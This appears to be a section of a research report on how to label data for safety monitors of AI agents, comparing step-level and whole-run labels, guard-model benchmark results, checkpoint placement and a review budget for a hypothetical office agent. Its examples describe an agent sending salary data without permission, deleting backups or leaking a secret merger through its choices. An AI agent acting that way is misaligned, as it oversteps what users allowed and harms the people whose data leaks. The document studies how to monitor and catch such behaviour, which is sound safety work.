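Suppose 100 runs have identical logs up to the point where the agent has copied salaries into a draft to the company's accountant. In 20 runs the agent sends the draft without permission, and in 80 it asks the user first. A labeller who knows the outcomes may mark the draft as a warning sign in the 20 bad runs and as harmless in the other 80. The monitor's input is the same in all 100 runs, so it can at best predict a 20% risk. Like any Q-value, that figure becomes inaccurate if further training changes how often the agent asks.

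DreamGuard uses targets of this kind deliberately. One part of the model learns to recognise immediate hazards, and another learns to predict upcoming ones. The second part's target is 1 at the first hazard and at the step before it, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. A harmless action can get the highest target just because a hazard followed it. Keeping the two parts separate at least prevents these targets from changing what counts as an immediate hazard.

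Gu and colleagues try to limit hindsight with a second model, which is given the log up to the current step and the proposed label, but not the verdict on the run. It can accept, revise or reject the label, and automatic checks rule out references to later events. This process should catch explanations that depend on what happened later, but the second model may still accept the proposed labels too readily.

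They also compare how often 14 monitors caught an unsafe run in time with how often they caught it at all. For 12 of the monitors, the two rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Such small differences are good evidence that the labels don't place the harm too early, but they can't show whether the labels place it too late, because the two rates would be identical if every label put the harm at the very end of the run.

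Matched runs deal with hindsight more directly. Gu and colleagues generated 512 pairs of runs that are identical until the boundary, where one becomes unsafe and the other stays safe. Every shared step has the label "continue", so a monitor can separate the two runs only by judging the action at the boundary. Zheng and colleagues similarly keep the log up to the first unsafe action and generate two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it carries on safely.

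Zheng and colleagues discard any plan without a unique first unsafe action. Their data are therefore better suited to identifying forbidden steps than gradual harms in which no single action stands out.

The people who labelled ToolComp's test data judged each step before the agent produced the next one, so they had no hindsight. If a step was wrong, they corrected it and the agent continued from the corrected version. No labelled step follows an uncorrected mistake, so the labels can't be used to measure how well a model judges an agent after one.

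### Skill at one unit may not carry over

Zheng and colleagues tested guard models on three benchmarks of whole runs (ATBench, R-Judge and ASSE-Security) and two of single actions (TS-Bench-Dojo and TS-Bench-Harm). The table gives average accuracy and average F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe cases a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | Runs: accuracy | Runs: F1 | Steps: accuracy | Steps: F1 |
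|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the base model for AgentDoG and StepGuard | 70.5 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG | 74.1 | 77.8 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard | 71.5 | 58.4 | 84.0 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 83.3 |

AgentDoG beats its base model on runs but does worse on steps. TS-Guard, which judges single tool calls, shows the opposite pattern, though its developers also created the two step benchmarks. StepGuard was trained on both steps and runs and does well on both. Its step F1 varies widely, from 93.0 on TS-Bench-Dojo to 75.2 on TS-Bench-Harm.

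When judging steps, AgentDoG seems to err mainly by flagging safe ones as unsafe. In a further analysis by Zheng and colleagues, it correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones. The base model mostly missed unsafe examples, correctly classifying 22.2% of them and 98.9% of safe ones.

One likely reason is that a whole-run label doesn't measure whether each action is unsafe. Suppose only the third action in a ten-step run is unsafe. A model that perfectly detects whether anything unsafe has happened so far would flag every step from the third to the tenth. If developers used it to detect unsafe actions, seven of those eight flags would be false alarms.

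Checking a run at every step gives a monitor more chances to flag a safe run by mistake. Gu and colleagues ran guard models step by step and counted a run as flagged if the model intervened at any point. AgentDoG flagged 59% of safe runs, and ShieldAgent, another model that judges whole runs, flagged 65%. Both did no better than chance on ATBench, where Zheng and colleagues had measured accuracies of 62% and 65%. A monitor that wrongly flags only 5% of safe steps would flag about 37% of safe nine-step runs if its errors were independent.

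*AgentDoG 1.5* also did poorly at separating unsafe runs from safe ones on the SafetyDrift benchmark. When Lin and colleagues used it to check actions before the agent executed them, it flagged 55.6% of unsafe runs and 59.3% of safe ones.

A model can detect that a run is unsafe without identifying what went wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 detected 87.1% of ATBench's unsafe runs but identified the right type of failure in only 13.5%. AgentDoG detected 88.9% and identified the right type in 16.5%. Both were far below the 67.3% that human annotators achieved for failure type on their sample.

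Most of these comparisons involve finished systems that differ in their training data and prompts as well as in the unit of their labels. Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the same base model and the same number of training examples. Adding step labels at intermediate points in a run also modestly improved judgments of whole runs, raising average accuracy from 80.4% to 83.8% and F1 from 82.0 to 83.4.

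Rewarding each step separately doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Gu and colleagues trained the same base model with three ways of assigning rewards:

| What the reward compares | Unsafe runs not caught in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of whole runs | 31.5% | 73.4% |
| Steps from anywhere in the same task | 34.8% | 74.3% |
| Responses to the same log so far | 26.4% | 70.1% |

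In the second method, the many routine steps dominated training. The third method avoids this by comparing only decisions made at the same point and by giving equal weight to safe steps and steps that need intervention. It caught more unsafe runs in time but also interrupted more safe ones, so its overall advantage over rewarding whole runs was small.

The final StepSafe model of the same size, which also learned from explanations and its own false alarms, missed 27.6% of unsafe runs and correctly cleared 80.0% of safe ones. StepGuard missed 32.7% and cleared 78.5%.

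### Step-trained and outcome-trained reward models

An early 2025 experiment by Nath and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels, but it measured correctness, not safety. They trained one reward model on step labels and another on whole-run labels, all generated by GPT-4o. Each reward model then chose the best of 30 attempts at each of ToolComp's 485 tasks. When an untuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters made the attempts, the reward model trained on step labels chose a correct answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the one trained on whole-run labels. After fine-tuning improved the Llama model's attempts, the reward model trained on step labels reached 60.3%, about 11 percentage points ahead of the other.

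That lead depends heavily on how developers combine the step scores into a score for the run:

| Score for the run | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product of step scores | 23.1% |

With any of the last three options, the step-trained model would have done much worse than the outcome-trained one. Nath and colleagues compared the options on the same tasks they used for the main result, so the 60.3% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

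The highest score works here because an agent can make a mistake, recover and still find the right answer. It would be a poor choice for a safety rule that one bad step can break, because a good final step doesn't undo a leak. The lowest score fits such a rule better but is more sensitive to a single wrong judgement.

Finer labels didn't help in this experiment. Judging the agent's reasoning, choice of tool and input to the tool separately reduced correct choices from 60.3% to 49.5%. The best version also used the tool's output, which doesn't exist yet when a monitor has to decide whether to allow an action. Without that output, the model that judged whole steps chose correctly 55.4% of the time.

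## Choosing what people should label

A coarse label covers more behaviour per judgement than a fine one, so developers can start by looking for the coarsest label that still identifies each rule.

| Kind of property | Coarsest label that can identify it | What stays ambiguous | What drives the number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden step | Yes or no on a whole episode, if some unsafe episode leaves the step as the only suspect; otherwise a step label | Steps that always occur together; steps the agent cannot reach | How rarely the step occurs, and how many episodes are clean |
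| Rule about history | The same, if the learner can see the relevant history | Later steps that only ever follow a violation | Whether a small memory, such as one bit, can sum up the history |
| Budget per episode | The total for an episode | How the total divides among the steps | How exactly people count, and coverage |
| Limit on a rate | A verdict on the policy | Which steps cause the errors | How low the limit is |
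| Relational property | A verdict on two matched runs, or on two batches of runs if the agent acts at random | Differences that the comparison ignores, such as choice of words | How small a difference matters, and how many outputs are possible |

The coarsest label is not always the cheapest, because a verdict on a long episode may contain very little information about its early steps.

### How far back an episode label reaches

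Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models an episode as a chain of stages. At each stage the work is in one of a few conditions, such as "in order" or "faulty". Suppose two hypotheses disagree about what one step does but agree about everything after it. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities they give to each condition $z$ right after the step, the size of their disagreement is

$$\Delta^2 = \sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)}.$$

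For example, $\Delta^2$ is 0.2 if one hypothesis gives "in order" a probability of 50% and the other gives it about 72%.

Later stages blur this difference, because work in different conditions can end up in the same condition at the next stage. If each stage preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference, at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$ is left after $k$ stages. Emadi proves that telling the hypotheses apart from final outcomes then takes a number of episodes of order $1/(\eta^k\Delta^2)$. With $n$ labelled episodes, the outcome can therefore help to judge a step only if it lies within about

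$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end. For $\eta=0.85$, $\Delta^2=0.2$ and $n=10{,}000$, this critical horizon is 47 steps. Labelling ten times as many episodes would extend it by only 14.

For a rule that stays broken once broken, $\eta$ is the chance that an episode that is still clean does not break the rule at the next step. An early violation becomes hard to detect because later violations would have made the episode unsafe anyway.

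| Chance of a new violation per step | $\eta$ | Critical horizon with 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 11 steps |
| 15% | 0.85 | 47 steps |
| 10% | 0.90 | 72 steps |
| 1% | 0.99 | 756 steps |

The first row corresponds to Ren and Xie's chain, and the last to an agent that rarely makes mistakes, for which yes-or-no labels work much better.

Emadi tested the formula on simulated chains with ten conditions and 1,000 outcomes per hypothesis. With $\eta=0.7$, the formula predicted a horizon of about 26 steps. A simple classifier was right 89% of the time on steps one stage before the end, but did no better than chance on steps about 23 or more stages before the end. These chains followed the model exactly, so the test doesn't show how quickly the signal fades for a real agent.

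The result seems to conflict with the proof by Jia and colleagues that episode totals are nearly as good as step rewards. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which that proof needs and which can get exponentially worse as episodes get longer. Another reason is that the lower bound applies to tests that use only the outcomes. A learner that also reads the logs can work backwards, finding which late states lead to bad outcomes and then which earlier states lead to those.

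Second, the two results address different goals. Suppose the work has a 3.9% chance of switching between "in order" and "faulty" at each stage, which also gives $\eta=0.85$. A step that immediately changes the chance of "in order" by 22 percentage points then changes it by only half a point 47 stages later. Someone who wants good outcomes on average loses little by ignoring such a step. But if the step is itself a violation, such as reading a file without permission, the harm has happened even though the step hardly affects the outcome.

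### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint is a judgement partway through an episode on whether the work is still in order. A step's effect then only has to show up at the next checkpoint, not in the final outcome. Emadi proves that if the signal fades at the same rate throughout, equal spacing is best for the step that is hardest to judge. With $m$ equally spaced checkpoints in $H$ steps, the longest gap is $H/(m+1)$, rounded up.

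One of Emadi's examples is a factory process with 50 stages and $\eta=0.85$, where a final test costs \$10 and a checkpoint costs \$50. The lower bound on the number of runs gives these minimum costs for an error of 0.1 (the chances of the two possible mistakes added together):

| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Minimum runs | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 13,700 | \$137,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 236 | \$14,200 |
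| 2 | 17 | 65 | \$7,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | \$4,400 |
| 5 | 9 | 18 | \$4,700 |

The first checkpoint cuts the minimum cost by about 90%, even though it costs five times as much as a final test. With 10,000 runs available, one checkpoint in the middle brings every stage within the critical horizon. Actual costs could be higher than the minimum, and the bound is not very informative when it requires only a few dozen runs.

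Checkpoints should be closer together where the signal fades faster. Emadi proves that placing each checkpoint as late as the number of labelled episodes allows, then repeating the process from there, uses the fewest checkpoints possible. In a customer journey of 50 contacts where the early ones blur the signal most, this rule places a single checkpoint, at contact 16.

Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the signal. A reviewer who gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time preserves 64% of the difference, which is about what three extra stages would preserve at $\eta=0.85$. In a noise-free simulation with 20 stages and three checkpoints, the largest error for any step was 0.41 when the checkpoints were equally spaced and 0.69 to 0.77 in three other arrangements.

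Running the agent several times from the same point is a weaker substitute. When Emadi had a language model solve school-level mathematics problems 16 times each, the attempts were so similar that they provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

Checkpoints also help only if the checker can recognise a fault. In another of Emadi's tests, a program rated the steps of 50 solutions. Eight solutions had a wrong final answer even though the program had approved at least 80% of their steps. Emadi uses these cases to argue against adding up step scores, since one bad step can ruin a solution. But in six of the eight, the program had approved every step, so no way of combining the scores would have caught the error.

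### Finding the first violation by halving

When a rule stays broken once broken, reviewers can find the first violation by choosing each checkpoint based on the previous answer. Suppose they know that a 64-step episode is unsafe. They first look at the state after step 32 and judge whether the episode is already unsafe. If it is, the first violation is among steps 1 to 32. Otherwise, it is among steps 33 to 64. Each answer halves the range, so six questions are enough to find the step.

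The answers also show which step made the episode unsafe. If the episode is still safe after step 40 and unsafe after step 41, step 41 is the only candidate, even if its effects appear in every later state.

Halving works best when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers give one verdict on each of 1,000 such episodes and find 20 unsafe ones. Finding the first violation in all 20 takes 120 more questions, for a total of 1,120 judgements, compared with 64,000 for labelling every step.

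The method can fail in several ways:

- The rule can recover, as the mail limit would if deleting a draft lowered the count. Reviewers could then search the wrong half.
- Reviewers make mistakes. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, all six are right only 74% of the time. Asking three people each question and taking the majority raises this to 96%, provided that their mistakes are independent.
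- Reviewers disagree about what "unsafe" means. In the salary example, some would answer yes once the agent has switched off the filter, and others only once it has sent the mail.
- The episode contains several violations. Halving finds only the first.

Halving also reduces the number of questions people answer, but not necessarily how much they read. Someone who must read 32 steps of a log to answer the first question might as well read from the beginning and stop at the first violation. Halving saves effort when a quick look at the state is enough, for example to see whether a backup still exists.

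### Choosing decisions from repeated runs

Developers can also use the agent's own behaviour to decide what to ask about. SABRE asks about actions on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SYNACT*, instead look for decisions that change how an episode ends. SynAct, their method for language-model agents, runs each task eight times and finds states that several runs reached. For each such state it measures how much the action $A$ reveals about the final outcome $O$:

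$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O\mid A).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four runs open one file, four open another and all eight end the same way, the score is 0. If each file leads to its own ending, the score is 1 bit. An expert then sees the highest-scoring decisions and writes a short rule for the agent.

The score doesn't require anyone to say which endings are good, so it can find important decisions even when all eight runs fail in different ways. It ignores actions that only one run took. Liu and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, a decision whose alternatives always lead to different endings scores at least 0.81 bits, and one that makes no difference scores exactly 0.

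SynAct raised the success rate in all 16 combinations of four kinds of task and four models, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 points in the best of ten rounds. The expert was another language model, Claude Opus. SynAct also gives the agent a second attempt after some failures, which may explain part of the gain.

There is little evidence that the choice of decisions to label mattered. In an earlier comparison, choosing decisions by SynAct's score led to larger gains than choosing them at random (12.5 points compared with 8.2). Under the final procedure, however, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish the two methods after one round.

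SynAct is also a poor way to find rare harms. If the agent takes an action 10% of the time in some state, the chance of seeing that action at least twice in eight runs is only 19%. If it takes the action once in a thousand times, the chance is about 1 in 36,000. The method also misses a mistake that the agent makes in every run, because there is no alternative to compare it with. And if the final outcome doesn't include the sent-mail folder, a leak may not affect the score.

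### Combining different kinds of label

Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of label can complement each other when each can tell apart some cost functions that the other cannot.

Q-values and episode totals are a good example. Q-values show which step is costly in the payroll case, but they cannot tell whether a mistyped email does 1 unit of harm per delivery or 0.5 per attempt. Totals settle the email but not the payroll file. Together they settle both, and in fact every cost that the agent can incur. Two cost functions with the same totals can differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of zero in the starting states. If they also have the same Q-values, the shaping must average to zero for every action:

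$$\Phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the largest absolute value of the potential is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so every potential is zero. The same holds without discounting if every episode ends, because final states have zero potential.

Experiments with mixed labels are less encouraging. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They trained a reward model on each kind and averaged the six models' predictions. Averaging matched the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, but in Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

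These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies when we keep only the rewards that fit all the data. Averaging six models instead lets one model's wrong prediction distort the result, even when another kind of label has ruled that prediction out. Metz and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that selected combinations of the models did better than all six together.

Adding an answer option can also help to a limited extent. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people say that two episodes are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other is safer. In their model, the answers depend only on the sum of the differences between the episodes and on how much those differences vary across objectives. With two objectives, unlimited answers determine the overall value of every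 episode and separate the two objectives, but they don't show which objective is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

Overall comparisons therefore cannot distinguish between the office agent's five rules, even if reviewers can decline to choose. Developers should ask reviewers about each rule by name.

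### Changing the environment

A second environment can separate steps that always occur together in the first, such as deletions and the notices they trigger. In a test office that sends no notices, comparisons between episodes show the penalty for a deletion alone. Subtracting it from the combined penalty in the first office gives the penalty for a notice.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as counts of deletions and notices. If a second environment allows the features to vary in a way that the first does not, even unlimited feedback from the first leaves an ambiguity that feedback from the second can reduce. Developers can check whether a second environment does this before collecting labels, because it depends on which events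 can occur separately, not on their weights in the reward.

Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks environments that complement each other, then picks questions within them. They tried it on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, ten of which were held out for testing. With the learned rewards, agents behaved optimally or nearly optimally in the held-out layouts. They did clearly worse when the same number of questions was spread at random.

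The feedback was simulated, though, and the algorithm used the true reward to choose its questions, so real developers should expect a smaller benefit. Combining demonstrations with other kinds of feedback also produced nearly optimal behaviour, but single kinds of feedback had already done about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing helped.

The best kind of feedback depended on the number of questions. With five questions, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one rules out many alternative rewards. With unlimited questions, comparisons did best. When questions were spread at random in a world with lava, letting a person stop the agent worked better than comparisons, because people stopped it just before it entered the lava, while random pairs of runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

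A change of environment can also make existing labels useless, as when the bounce rate of mistyped emails changes and the labels report only expected harm. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects not only Q-values but everything computed from them, such as advantages. Developers can solve it by labelling the new office as well. Let a delivered email cost $x$ and a bounced one $y$. If reviewers report an expected harm of 0.5 where half of such emails bounce and 0.9 where only 10% do, then

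$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9,$$

so $x=1$ and $y=0$. With labels from the old office alone, the expected harm in the new one could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, even if every cost must lie between 0 and 1.

### A labelling plan for the office agent

Suppose the developers can pay for 200 hours (12,000 minutes) of review, reading a whole log takes two minutes, and answering a question about a single action or mail takes half a minute. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others.

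| Rule | What people label | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a backup | 200 kinds of deletion, with two reviewers for each | 200 |
| Confirm before sending | 300 outside mails, each with its full log | 600 |
| At most ten outside mails | 200 addresses that may or may not be outside | 100 |
| Keep the merger secret | 780 mails, half from runs in which the agent knew of the merger | 390 |
| All of these | Tracing violations and settling disagreements | 710 |
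| Wrongful sends in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes | 5,000 logs drawn at random | 10,000 |

For the backup rule, reviewers judge deletions the agent could make, without waiting for it to make one. A program can then block the kinds they forbid. The main risk is that their list omits some other way of destroying a backup, such as overwriting it with an empty file.

For the confirmation rule, developers give the reviewers and the learner the bit that records an unconfirmed read. They should choose emails in which reading, confirming and sending vary separately, including cases where the user confirmed a different email or confirmed before the agent read the file. Otherwise the learner may learn a rule about something that only tends to accompany a violation.

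The mail limit needs hardly any human judgement. The limit is known to be ten and a program can count the emails, so people only have to decide which addresses are outside the company.

For the secrecy rule, the agent does the same scheduling tasks 390 times knowing about the merger and 390 times without knowing. Reviewers note which day each email proposes, without knowing which group it came from. If the share of emails proposing Tuesday differs by less than about 4 percentage points between the groups, developers can be 95% confident that the true difference is below 10 points. Lowering that limit to 1 point would take about 100 times as many emails, or 650 hours of review. If the agent's choices are random, no sample can prove that the difference is exactly zero, so developers have to decide how large a leak they can tolerate. Leaks through the choice of words would need a separate test.

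The budget is too small to certify the limit on wrongful sends. Suppose half of all episodes contain no outside mail, so a program can clear them without a reviewer. The 5,000 readings then cover about 10,000 episodes. If none contains a wrongful send, the $3/n$ bound shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is three times the limit. Using all 200 hours on this rule would lower the bound only to 2.5 in 10,000. Certifying the limit would take 15,000 readings, or 500 hours.

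The labels collected for the other rules cannot make up the shortfall, because they are not a random sample. The 5,000 logs must also come from the final version of the agent, so this part of the review cannot start until training ends.

Importance sampling, as used by Angell and colleagues, could bring the test within budget if it saved as much here as it did for single answers, but nobody has shown that it works for long episodes. A safer option is to release the agent but require users to approve every outside mail. Each approval or refusal is then a label that takes no reviewer time, and a refusal stops the wrongful mail. After about 30,000 episodes without a refusal, developers could drop the requirement if users had read the mails rather than approved them out of habit. Reviewers can check this by reading a random sample of the approved mails.
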